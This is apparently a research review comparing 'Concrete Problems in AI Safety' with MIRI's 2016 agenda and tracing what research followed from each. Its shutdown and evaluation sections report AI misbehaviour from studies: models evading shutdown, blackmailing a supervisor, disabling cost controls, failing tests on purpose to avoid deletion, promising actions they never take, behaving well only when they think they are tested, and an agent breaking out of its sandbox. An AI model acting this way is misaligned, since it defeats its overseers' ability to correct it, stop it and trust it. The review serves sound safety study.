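Language models can put their doubts into words, which should make asking easier, but they are still poor judges of what they know. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five, and proposes a form of reinforcement learning to improve their self-assessment. If developers give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model can only gain by guessing. A KWIK learner has reason to ask instead of guess, because one wrong answer counts as total failure and a question does not.

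A model can also learn the wrong rule for when to ask questions. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before doing a sum. It then correctly handled sums with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask about what you don't know" and "always ask something first".

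The same reasoning applies to models that recognise when they are being tested, as GPT-5.5 did in the transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected. Evaluation awareness is a distributional shift between testing and use, and how much the shift matters depends on the model's own judgement. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 5% of real work for a test, and misbehaves whenever it believes that nobody is testing it. It will misbehave in 10% of tests and 95% of real use. Reweighting the test results won't reveal this if the model relies on details that appear only in tests, because none of the tests then resembles real use.

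A model that has learned to "behave well when tested" acts the same as one that has learned to "behave well" on every test it recognises, however varied the tests are. Developers can tell the two apart only by using tests that the model mistakes for real work, or by having people or trusted systems judge a sample of what it does for its users. The second method finds the fault only after the model is in use, which is too late by MIRI's standard if the first mistake is serious.

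## Problems that appeared on only one list

Two of the five unpaired problems in MIRI's chart, mild optimization and conservative concepts, have already come up alongside related work. The others are safe exploration, from Concrete Problems, and robust human imitation and averting instrumental incentives, from the MIRI agenda. These three are more closely related than the chart suggests. Imitating people is one way to avoid dangerous exploration, and may also be one reason language models sometimes resist shutdown.

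### Learning without accidents

An RL agent has to try actions that look worse than the best one it has found so far, or it will never find a better one. The simplest methods pick such actions at random, or assume that unfamiliar actions will turn out well. Neither method tries to avoid danger. In an Atari game, the agent loses some points, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because a bad plan that an agent follows consistently can do more damage than random movements.

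"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that an agent exploring its environment would often need only a little prior knowledge to avoid danger. In the paper's example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

Engineers could already handle simple cases, for example by programming a helicopter to ignore what it had learned and climb whenever it got too close to the ground. This works if the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

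Another general approach is to change what the agent maximises. Suppose one way of mopping earns 10 points every time. Another earns 12 points 999 times in 1,000, but once in 1,000 it shorts a socket and loses 1,000 points. The second method averages about 11 points, so an ordinary learner, which maximises its average score, chooses it. A risk-sensitive learner, which might maximise its worst result or penalise variation, chooses the first, but only if it has information about the risk of a short circuit before causing one.

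An agent can get some of that knowledge from expert demonstrations, and then explore only small departures from what the expert did. It can also make its mistakes in a simulator, though it should still be more cautious in the real world because no simulator captures everything. Or it can explore freely where its mistakes are reversible. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or a trusted control program will have time to rescue it. Asking a person about every risky action raises the problem of scalable oversight, and the agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

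Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. It probably received this attention because anyone who trained a real robot by trial and error could run into it, even without advanced AI.

The absence of safe exploration from MIRI's list is hard to explain, because the guarantee Taylor and colleagues gave as an example, no significant mistakes after a certain period, allows any number of mistakes before then. Their preferred method for ambiguous cases covers part of this gap, since from the first day a KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner asks when it is unsure instead of guessing.

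### Safety Gym

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a set of test environments with many different kinds of pitfall. On 21 November 2019 OpenAI released something similar, *Safety Gym*, which its announcement describes as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei wrote the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

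The benchmark has 18 environments, which combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles. A robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding fragile vases, forbidden areas and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

Ray and colleagues score the task and the harm separately. Let r be the reward at each step, let c be 1 if the agent does something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise, and let d be a limit that the designer chooses:

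maximise the expected sum of r, subject to: expected sum of c ≤ d

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the limit. TRPO is similar to PPO.

| Method | Task reward | Excess over the limit | Rate of unsafe steps during training |
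|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring the limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with an adjusted penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with an adjusted penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The agents that roughly kept to the limit gave up at least two thirds of the reward. The last column measures safe exploration. For every 1,000 unsafe steps PPO took during training, the best of the safer learners took about 245. Constrained policy optimization, which is designed to stay within the limit at every update, did surprisingly badly.

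Critics of this approach point out that somebody still has to specify the costs, and an agent with the wrong costs is unsafe. Ray and colleagues replied that a system could learn costs from human judgements, as it can learn rewards. They also expected a rule such as "do not hit people" to transfer between jobs better than a reward for assembling a particular product. They rejected reversibility as a definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

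*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extends the benchmark and compares algorithms for single robots on 40 navigation tasks and 6 tasks with speed limits. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces a method that stayed within a limit of 20 on two of the easier original tasks, while the methods it was compared with exceeded the limit in most episodes.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to such limits because nobody would accept a set number of collisions with people. They tried instead to eliminate unsafe steps. On one of the hardest navigation tasks, their method completed 68% of episodes without a violation. A competing method reached 88%, but its average reward was negative. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues also assume that training happens in simulation, where accidents do no harm, and leave safe exploration out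 of scope. They therefore use a successor of Safety Gym to test how safe an agent is after it has learned, although the benchmark was also meant to test safety during learning.

### What pretraining on text changed

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" pointed out that buying a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text before they do anything by trial and error, and their training text covers hazards such as wet mops and electrical outlets. This removes much of the danger that the paper described, which came from agents that didn't understand the consequences of what they tried.

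It doesn't remove exploration, because a model still makes many different attempts at each task during reinforcement learning. If the model can use a command line or a network connection, those attempts have real effects. In 2019, Ray and colleagues had similarly expected training to move into the real world, because they thought interactions between people and AI would be too hard to simulate.

Running the tools in an isolated environment is a form of bounded exploration, and it is only as safe as the boundary. In July 2026 the boundary failed during an evaluation, not training, and an agent broke into a company's computers. This was a different kind of danger from the one described in 2016, because the agent knew what a break-in was. Pretraining seems to have shifted the problem from agents that don't know an action is harmful to agents that know and take it anyway because it helps them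 succeed. Better simulators and more pretraining text won't fix that problem.

### Imitating a person

Taylor and colleagues were instead interested in imitation because they doubted that anyone could write down human values in full, or be confident that a system had learned the right ones. They suggested giving the system the goal of doing what a trusted person would do after some time to think. If it succeeds, the outcome should be no worse than if that person had the system's abilities.

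To make the problem of imitating a person precise, MIRI imagined a system that receives a question in ordinary language and has to produce the answer a particular person would give. The system learns from a large collection of questions that the person has already answered. MIRI wanted a measurable score that improves as the imitation improves, and a statistical guarantee that the system would eventually answer well. A careless definition could have absurd results, such as the system operating on the person's brain to find out what they would have said.

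Taylor and colleagues discussed two ways to train a system to imitate a person. In the adversarial method, a second system is trained to distinguish the imitator's answers from the person's. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical nonsense. The other method uses variational autoencoders, networks that learn a compressed description of their data and generate new examples from it. Taylor and colleagues considered these particularly promising, but noted that they can imitate efficiently only with "reversible" algorithms, which is a strict limitation.

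The developers of today's language models mostly used neither. They trained a network to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) in text that people had written, by minimising:

loss = −average of log( probability the model gave to the word that actually came next )

This is a measurable score of the kind Taylor and colleagues wanted. Suppose a person answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.69 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and to 0.76 if it gives 0.9. The loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the person's rate. Developers then commonly trained the model further on requests paired with answers people had written, which is very close to the collection of x and y in the MIRI agenda.

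Despite the resemblance, MIRI shouldn't get much credit for the method, since next-word prediction was much older than 2016. What developers built also differs from the agenda's goal. MIRI had one trusted person in mind, whereas a language model learns from millions of strangers, some of them mistaken or malicious. Developers also lack the guarantee MIRI wanted, because a model with a low average loss can still give a very bad answer.

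The biggest difference is that developers now go beyond imitation and train models directly on tasks that a program can score. Taylor and colleagues had wondered whether imitation would work for jobs as hard as designing a new type of jet engine. The system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering. Direct training avoids this difficulty but brings back the incentive for reward hacking, which pure imitation removes. Developers still start with imitation, then penalize the model for drifting too far from that starting point.

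Imitation also passes on human motives. People generally don't want to die, and many machines in fiction don't either. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that even an agent that is only playing a character with a survival instinct can do real harm once it has tools.

### Why most goals favour staying on

MIRI's last problem can arise in an agent with no such instinct. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first, so its expected score is 8. If it can disable the switch for a penalty of half a point, its expected score rises to 9.5. The calculation is the same whatever the points are for, and a similar one applies to acquiring money or computing power. Taylor and colleagues took the argument from Steve Omohundro, who had also argued that an agent would protect its present goals, since it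 would be unlikely to achieve them if somebody replaced them. In 2021 Alex Turner, the MIRI agenda's co-author Andrew Critch and others proved a version of the argument about shutdown. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when shutdown cuts off every other outcome.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this argument shows less than people often suppose. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and these may outweigh its reasons to stay on. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an agent with those goals would have some reason to accept a shutdown that prevented it. This is a fair objection to treating the argument as a proof of disaster. But it depends on the agent having goals that outweigh the incentive to stay on, and the main difficulty is giving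 it those goals.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down on request can give it a reason to block the request or to provoke one, depending on the size of the reward. If finishing the task is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 6, the agent gains by blocking the request. If shutting down is worth 12, the agent gains by making people want to switch it off, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024, which Thorstad sets out. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably prevent the press, and an agent that prefers what happens when someone does will press the button itself.

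A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives. But the designer would have to keep adjusting it as the task became more or less likely to succeed, and the agent would have no reason to repair a broken switch. Taylor and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to cause or prevent a change in its goals, an incentive to keep such changes possible, and accurate beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism. They knew of no design with all three properties. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues for agents that want to shut down, and treats manipulation as a less serious danger than MIRI did.

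Concrete Problems mentions shutdown once, in its section on side effects. Amodei and colleagues note that research on cooperation between a person and an agent could help ensure that the agent doesn't block the person from shutting it down. They call this "an interesting problem in its own right" but don't discuss it further.

The research they had in mind relies on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. Suppose an agent thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −10. Its expected score is 0 if it goes ahead, but 5 if it lets a well-informed person stop the plan when it is bad, so it has a reason to leave its off switch alone. But if the agent is certain that the plan is worth 10, the switch can only lower its expected score. A person who wrongly stops good plans 10% of the time would lower it by one point. Taylor and colleagues made the same objection. In their example,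 a system becomes wrongly convinced that people value only the sensation of pleasure, which gives it a strong incentive to seize resources and put as many people as possible on opiates.

### Shutdown experiments on language models

Researchers at Palisade tested whether language models resist being shut down. As Thorstad describes the study, they gave thirteen models maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

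Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. Anything other than immediately requesting the next problem counted as a failure, even trying to save work first.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
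| Shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

Google DeepMind researchers concluded that the model had resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted, and that the test gave little evidence of a survival drive. A commenter on the post objected that the model had still reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, which is the reasoning that worries people about more capable systems.

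Both sides are largely right, because they are discussing different claims. MIRI argued that a system would stay on to finish its task, which doesn't require a survival drive. Such a system has no reason to resist shutdown once the task is done, as in the last row. That row is therefore evidence against systems valuing their own existence, but not against instrumental incentives. The two rows above it are more encouraging, because in them a clear instruction outweighed the incentive every time. It is still unclear whether developers can foresee every case that needs such an instruction.

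In a more dramatic test by Anthropic's researchers, a model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in many runs. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. Rules against such behaviour reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

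Rates are much lower under ordinary working conditions. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks, such as saving a long computing job before a cost-control system stopped it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling the cost controls or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models were responsible for about two thirds of those. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not succeed, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the instrumental account well, since the models broke the rules mostly when they had no other way to finish the task.

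Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, instead tested whether models changed their judgments when they changed roles. They showed 23 models the test scores of an existing system and a slightly better replacement, and had each model play both systems in turn. Most models sided with their assigned system in both roles in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%. When playing the existing system, models often invented switching costs that they dismissed when playing the replacement. But a model that argues for its own installation isn't preserving anything, so the test may partly measure how readily a model takes the side it is given.

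Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 142 scenarios and 15 models. In each scenario, a simulated person hands an agent a decision about the agent itself, and the agent has tools to carry it out. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the person did not get the outcome they needed. The definition of self-preservation is broad enough to include handing the decision back to the person, which may be reasonable. This accounts for 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases. Agents resisted most often when they had to give up access or computing power (69% of runs), which is consistent with Omohundro's argument about resources.

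The most informative results come from pairs of scenarios that differ only in who or what stands to lose:

| Behaviour | Only the agent stands to lose | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Failing a knowledge test on purpose | 24%, if a high score means deletion | 5%, if the score has no such consequence |
| Mislabelling data for a lie detector | 21%, if it will monitor the agent | 7%, if it will monitor somebody else |
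| Resisting an order to uninstall itself | 10% | 54%, if a free clinic's only notes would go too |
| Resisting a cost cut | 51% | 64%, if the cut removes an ordinary tool |

The first two rows are hard to explain by conflicting instructions, because the agent behaves worse when its own future is at stake. They don't show whether the agent is making an instrumental calculation or imitating how people and fictional machines behave. In the last two rows, agents resist more when something other than themselves is at risk, so much of what these tests count as self-preservation is concern for the work or for other people.

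In 35% of these cases, the agent promised to take the required step but never did, so reading the conversations would not have been enough to find them. The tests also mainly check whether agents avoid shutdown, so an agent that provoked its own shutdown would pass most of them. Taylor and colleagues had warned about both faults.

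## What each programme produced after 2016

In May 2016, MIRI announced that half of its research team (Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch) would spend most of their time on the problems in its new agenda for at least a year. Concrete Problems came with no such commitment, and its authors mostly worked on its proposals as part of their own jobs.

### MIRI's scores for its own progress

In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) expected five people to make modest progress on the agenda by the end of the year: the three above, Stuart Armstrong, and Ryan Carey, a data scientist who joined in September to assist Taylor. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, thought it was harder to predict whether there would be any big breakthroughs because the programme was so new.

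The progress was smaller than Soares had expected. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives scores on a scale where 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable:

| Research area | Predicted for 2016 | Achieved in 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
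| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter reasoners) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

MIRI classified most of its work on the new agenda under the first two areas, though it said the fit was loose. Both areas are wider than the new agenda, but the low scores are still informative because MIRI scored each area by its largest single result. If the best result in all of error tolerance was limited, so was the new agenda's best result in that area.

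The other three areas belong to the older agenda, which progressed very well that year. Scott Garrabrant's "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, was possibly the most significant technical result MIRI had produced. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) explained the shortfall elsewhere by saying that the new work was still very preliminary and that staff had spent much of the year writing up results and proposals.

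Open Philanthropy commissioned detailed reviews of MIRI's research before giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and four of the Concrete Problems authors (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt) were among the reviewers. All five results the reviewers considered came from MIRI's older agenda. Open Philanthropy did not review the new machine-learning agenda thoroughly because MIRI had done very little work on it by then. The funder hoped that the change of direction would improve MIRI's research but worried that MIRI had less of an advantage in work closer to standard machine learning.

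### The papers that came from the agenda

MIRI's reviews of 2016 and 2017 list only a few pieces of work in the areas the agenda covered:

- *Two Problems with Causal-Counterfactual Utility Indifference*, about a scheme for making an agent indifferent to changes in its goals.
- Posts by Taylor and Carey on online learning, in which a system learns from cases as they arrive. One of these was *Bias-Detecting Online Learners*.
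- Taylor's analysis of how errors might spread through a system of people who consult one another.
- Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which argues that an agent that is learning what people want may still ignore a shutdown command if its model of their wishes is wrong in the wrong way.

All of this work is theoretical, and much of it is in short posts. Carey also set up machine-learning software for a project with LaVictoire, but neither review lists a result from it. MIRI held three workshops on the agenda in 2016 and covered it again at a workshop in 2017. The agenda was republished as a book chapter in 2020.

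More practically, MIRI helped put together a set of safety environments for OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing RL agents. In one, an agent has to swing up a pendulum but sees its reward only some of the time. This closely resembles an experiment that "Concrete Problems" had proposed for scalable oversight, so MIRI helped create an early test of one of that paper's ideas.

### MIRI changes course

By the spring of 2017, Taylor and two colleagues were working on a different question: whether an idealised method of prediction could give rise to subsystems with goals of their own. MIRI's senior staff had also come to think that artificial general intelligence might arrive sooner than they had believed, and that it was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day. Although the agenda rested on much the same assumption, MIRI planned to spend the year exploring new directions and to keep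 that work private until at least late 2017.

The team then broke up. MIRI (2018) reported that the researchers working on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms. Taylor left MIRI in 2017. Critch went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Carey to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he wrote his later paper on quantilizers. These departures were the biggest reason MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017 instead of the $2.25 million it had forecast.

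MIRI had reduced its focus on the agenda's problems because it found the work "less obviously tractable than our other research agendas thus far", though it still considered the problems highly important and said that it revisited them regularly. It was also hiring software engineers to run experiments for new lines of research that it mostly did not describe in public.

MIRI's 2017 score for "robust delegation" does not show that work on the machine-learning agenda recovered. MIRI (2017) moved most of the agenda into this new category in its December 2017 fundraising appeal, and later gave the category 4 out of 5 for 2017, against a prediction of 1. However, the earlier scores listed for robust delegation are exactly those of Vingean reflection, and the main achievement credited to it was progress on an older problem about how a reasoner can trust its successors. MIRI never published separate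 2017 scores for error tolerance and value specification.

MIRI kept some of its research private, so some work on the eight problems may never have been published. Any unpublished work was probably not extensive, because MIRI reported reducing its focus on the agenda and losing the people who had worked on it.

### Where the authors of Concrete Problems went

Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in 2016 and led its work on safety. In 2021 he and Olah were among the founders of Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. Christiano joined OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Schulman, already at OpenAI, developed PPO, the learning algorithm used as a baseline in Safety Gym, and worked on training language models from human feedback. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. These positions gave the authors access to large models and the computing power to train them.

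Several of the experiments proposed in Concrete Problems took place in some form within a few years:

| Proposal in 2016 | What researchers built | Authors of Concrete Problems involved |
|---|---|---|
| Show an agent its reward only occasionally | Reward predictors trained on human comparisons (2017) | Christiano, Amodei |
| Let an agent distort its own perceptions | The tomato garden in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) | None |
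| Have an agent move a block without breaking vases | Grid worlds with crates and vases (from 2017), SafeLife (2019) | None |
| Build a set of environments with varied pitfalls | Safety Gym (2019) | Amodei |

The match is loose in places. For example, the 2017 agents never saw their true reward. The line of work that began with those agents also went furthest. In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Amodei and Christiano applied the same method to the language model GPT-2, and developers later used it for chatbots.

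Google Scholar listed 3,661 citations of Concrete Problems about nine years after it came out, according to a retrospective blog post. The MIRI agenda has far fewer. Concrete Problems also has more follow-up research on side effects and oversight. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of very powerful AI, warns that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, and that topics with a wider audience can dominate the counts.

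In a footnote to its 2017 strategy, MIRI wrote that the publication of Concrete Problems had caused it to spend less time on outreach to AI researchers in general. It worked more with people it already knew at OpenAI, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere, and by then it had a joint research project with DeepMind.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (November 2017), by Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Victoria Krakovna and others, was the most direct attempt to turn the 2016 problems into tests. It covers eight problems, each in a small grid world.

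In each world, the agent sees an ordinary reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call the problem one of specification when the two differ, and one of robustness when they agree but the reward is hard to earn reliably. Suppose a shortcut saves an agent four steps, worth a point each, and a supervisor who sees the agent take it deducts 30 points. Taking the shortcut gains the agent 4 points when the supervisor is away and loses it 26 when the supervisor is there. The hidden score deducts the 30 points in both cases, so an agent that avoids the shortcut only when supervised does badly on it.

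| Problem | Type | What the agent faces |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Specification | A button that stops anyone from interrupting it |
| Side effects | Specification | A box that it can push into a corner for good |
| Absent supervisor | Specification | A shortcut that costs points only when someone is watching |
| Reward gaming | Specification | A boat race with a loophole, and a garden with a bucket that makes dry tomatoes look watered |
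| Self-modification | Robustness | Whisky that earns points but makes it move at random |
| Distributional shift | Robustness | Lava that has moved since training |
| Adversaries | Robustness | A choice of two boxes that a friend or an enemy has filled |
| Safe exploration | Robustness | An island surrounded by water that it must never enter |

Leike and colleagues tested two standard deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learns a probability for taking each action. Rainbow learns the value of each action and usually takes the best one, but sometimes moves at random to explore.

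On the specification problems, both agents quickly learned to earn close to the maximum reward, but in most of these worlds their hidden scores fell well short. Rainbow sometimes did better, largely by accident. In the boat race, an agent can earn reward by going back and forth over one marker instead of completing laps, and Rainbow's random moves kept interrupting this pattern.

The robustness results were more varied. Both agents mastered the lava world they trained in and failed when the lava moved. Both usually reached the goal on the island, but each fell into the water more than a hundred times while learning. The world did provide a reading of the distance to the water, which neither algorithm was designed to use. With the boxes, A2C did nearly as well as possible because it learned to choose at random, whereas Rainbow was predictable and the enemy could exploit it. Rainbow also drank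 the whisky. The standard version judges actions as if it will make no random moves afterwards, so it ignored the main cost of being drunk. A variant that took its random moves into account left the whisky alone. (The whisky test doesn't apply to A2C, which explores in a different way.)

These agents had no safety features, and their reward contained no information about the hidden score, so their failures on the specification problems are unsurprising. The suite was valuable because other researchers could use it to test remedies. Researchers working on impact measures soon adapted the box and off-switch worlds. Leike and colleagues warned that a method tuned to these worlds would not count as progress.

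Four of the eight problems come directly from Concrete Problems: side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and safe exploration. Safe interruptibility is closer to MIRI's problem of instrumental incentives. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) provided the theory behind it. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, who also worked on the grid worlds, wrote that paper with Armstrong, then a MIRI research associate.

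### Later agendas

Leike and colleagues' 2018 paper on reward modelling set out five challenges for any system that learns its reward from people. One was reward hacking, which kept its name from "Concrete Problems". Two others were problems from that paper under new names. The amount of feedback is scalable oversight, and the difference between the cases people judge and the cases the agent meets is distributional shift. The fourth, unacceptable outcomes, covers results so bad that the agent must never cause them, even while learning, which combines safe exploration with the strict standard MIRI wanted. The fifth was the gap between the reward a system has learned and what the trained agent does.

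*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) was a more deliberate successor to Concrete Problems. Schulman and Steinhardt wrote it with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. Like the 2016 paper, it presented problems that were ready for research, grouped under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Distributional shift falls mainly under the first two, since a system should withstand unusual conditions and detect them, while flawed objectives fall under alignment. External safety, which was new, covers dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks.

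*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses none of the thirteen problem names from 2016 in its table of contents or executive summary. Its four main headings are risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and societal resilience. These headings follow the stages at which a safeguard can act, so a single problem from 2016 may be relevant to several of them.

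Some of the 2016 problems are still easy to recognise. Casper and Mindermann prioritise tests that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways of checking oversight that developers have delegated to other AI systems. A companion report on AI agents includes interruptibility, human oversight and "least privilege" among its ten principles. Least privilege means giving an agent no more access than its job requires, which would prevent many side effects without any formula for impact. The biggest addition is deliberate misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Concrete Problems was about accidents, and none of MIRI's eight problems concerned malicious users.

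### Which of the thirteen problems survive

In the table, a name survives if later researchers kept using it for a substantial body of work. The first five problems are from Concrete Problems and the other eight are from the MIRI agenda.

| Problem in 2016 | Fate | Present form |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Same name | Mostly research on RL agents |
| Reward hacking | Same name | Mostly language models that cheat on tasks |
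| Scalable oversight | Same name | Supervision of stronger systems by weaker ones |
| Safe exploration | Same name | Mostly robots and simulated control |
| Distributional shift | Same name | Machine learning in general |
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Another name | Goal misgeneralization |
| Robust human imitation | Another name | Training on text and answers that people wrote |
| Informed oversight | Another name | Scalable oversight, eliciting latent knowledge |
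| Generalizable environmental goals | Another name | Partly eliciting latent knowledge |
| Conservative concepts | Dropped out | |
| Impact measures | Same name | Also called impact regularizers |
| Mild optimization | Another name | Limits on reward over-optimization |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Another name | Shutdown resistance, self-preservation |

Researchers still use all five names from "Concrete Problems" but only one of MIRI's eight. Even so, only one of the thirteen topics has dropped out of research altogether. "Another name" means that later researchers worked on much the same problem, but it doesn't imply that they got it from MIRI.

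Conservative concepts is the hardest topic to classify. Developers train reward models on inputs designed to fool them, which serves a similar purpose, but none of the later agendas has a heading for Taylor and colleagues' stricter idea.

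## Why one framing led to more experiments, and whether that is the right measure

Concrete Problems led to more experiments than the MIRI agenda, and the obvious explanation is that it framed its problems concretely. This explanation assumes that researchers can test a problem now if it concerns existing systems, and that tests attract other researchers, who repeat them and build on the results. If both assumptions hold, and MIRI's problems could not yet be tested in this way, then the concrete framing explains the difference.

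Amodei and colleagues made a similar case. Most public discussion of AI accidents had been about superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. They thought such extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could make the discussion speculative and imprecise, and they cited two academic critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had said so. They also cared about small accidents, which could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems. In the interview Conn recorded, Amodei said researchers should "for now" keep to the kinds of scenario people had already built, which would leave them better equipped if stranger ones came up. He therefore expected the concrete work to carry over to later systems, the assumption MIRI disputed.

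### Could researchers test only one of the lists?

The first premise is mostly right, but it separates the two lists less clearly than their titles suggest. Amodei and colleagues described their ideas on side effects and reward hacking as preliminary. They suspected that these two problems had received little study because they may become dangerous only when an agent is quite sophisticated and its environment is complex. Researchers who wanted to study them in 2017 had to build toy worlds where these failures could happen.

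The MIRI agenda also proposed experiments. Besides the games with glitches, Taylor and colleagues suggested a way to start on conservative concepts. Researchers could combine existing methods for finding the important features of an object with methods for spotting unusual ones, then look for where the combination fails. But most of their suggestions began with defining or formalising something. They wrote that they had spent less time than Amodei and colleagues on areas with existing research to build on, and more on entirely new directions.

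Each section of Concrete Problems reviews known methods and suggests a test, whereas a graduate student starting on one of MIRI's problems would often first have to work out what the problem was. This is a real advantage for Concrete Problems, but it comes from groundwork that Amodei and colleagues could also have done for a more extreme scenario.

### Who joined in

The second premise fits researchers' attitudes in 2016. Conn watched all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI and often heard researchers insist that talks should cover only short-term issues. The same researchers then described work on control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced AI. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which used a cleaning robot as its example,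 let such researchers work on safety without taking a position on superintelligence.

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* is weak evidence that Concrete Problems got other researchers interested in its problems. Gridworlds took half of its problems from Concrete Problems and shared no authors with it, but three of its eight authors (Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg) had given Amodei and colleagues detailed feedback on Concrete Problems, so they were interested before it came out. The later papers on side effects that cite Concrete Problems and not the MIRI agenda are somewhat better evidence, although a citation doesn't show why somebody chose a topic.

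The list probably had little effect on research into other problems. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had sizable literatures in 2016, and researchers would have written many of the later papers on them anyway. Counting every paper on the five problems would credit the list with those papers too.

### Other explanations

Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote Concrete Problems, also worked on the most influential experiment to come from it, which trained agents on human comparisons. Christiano had been writing about AI control before the list existed, and he later worked at a laboratory with the computing power to try such ideas, so he might well have run the experiment even if nobody had published a list.

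Amodei has since made a similar point about AI companies. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he defends Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for other AI companies and says it works far better if the company setting the example is at the frontier. Research ideas probably also spread faster from the laboratories that build the leading systems.

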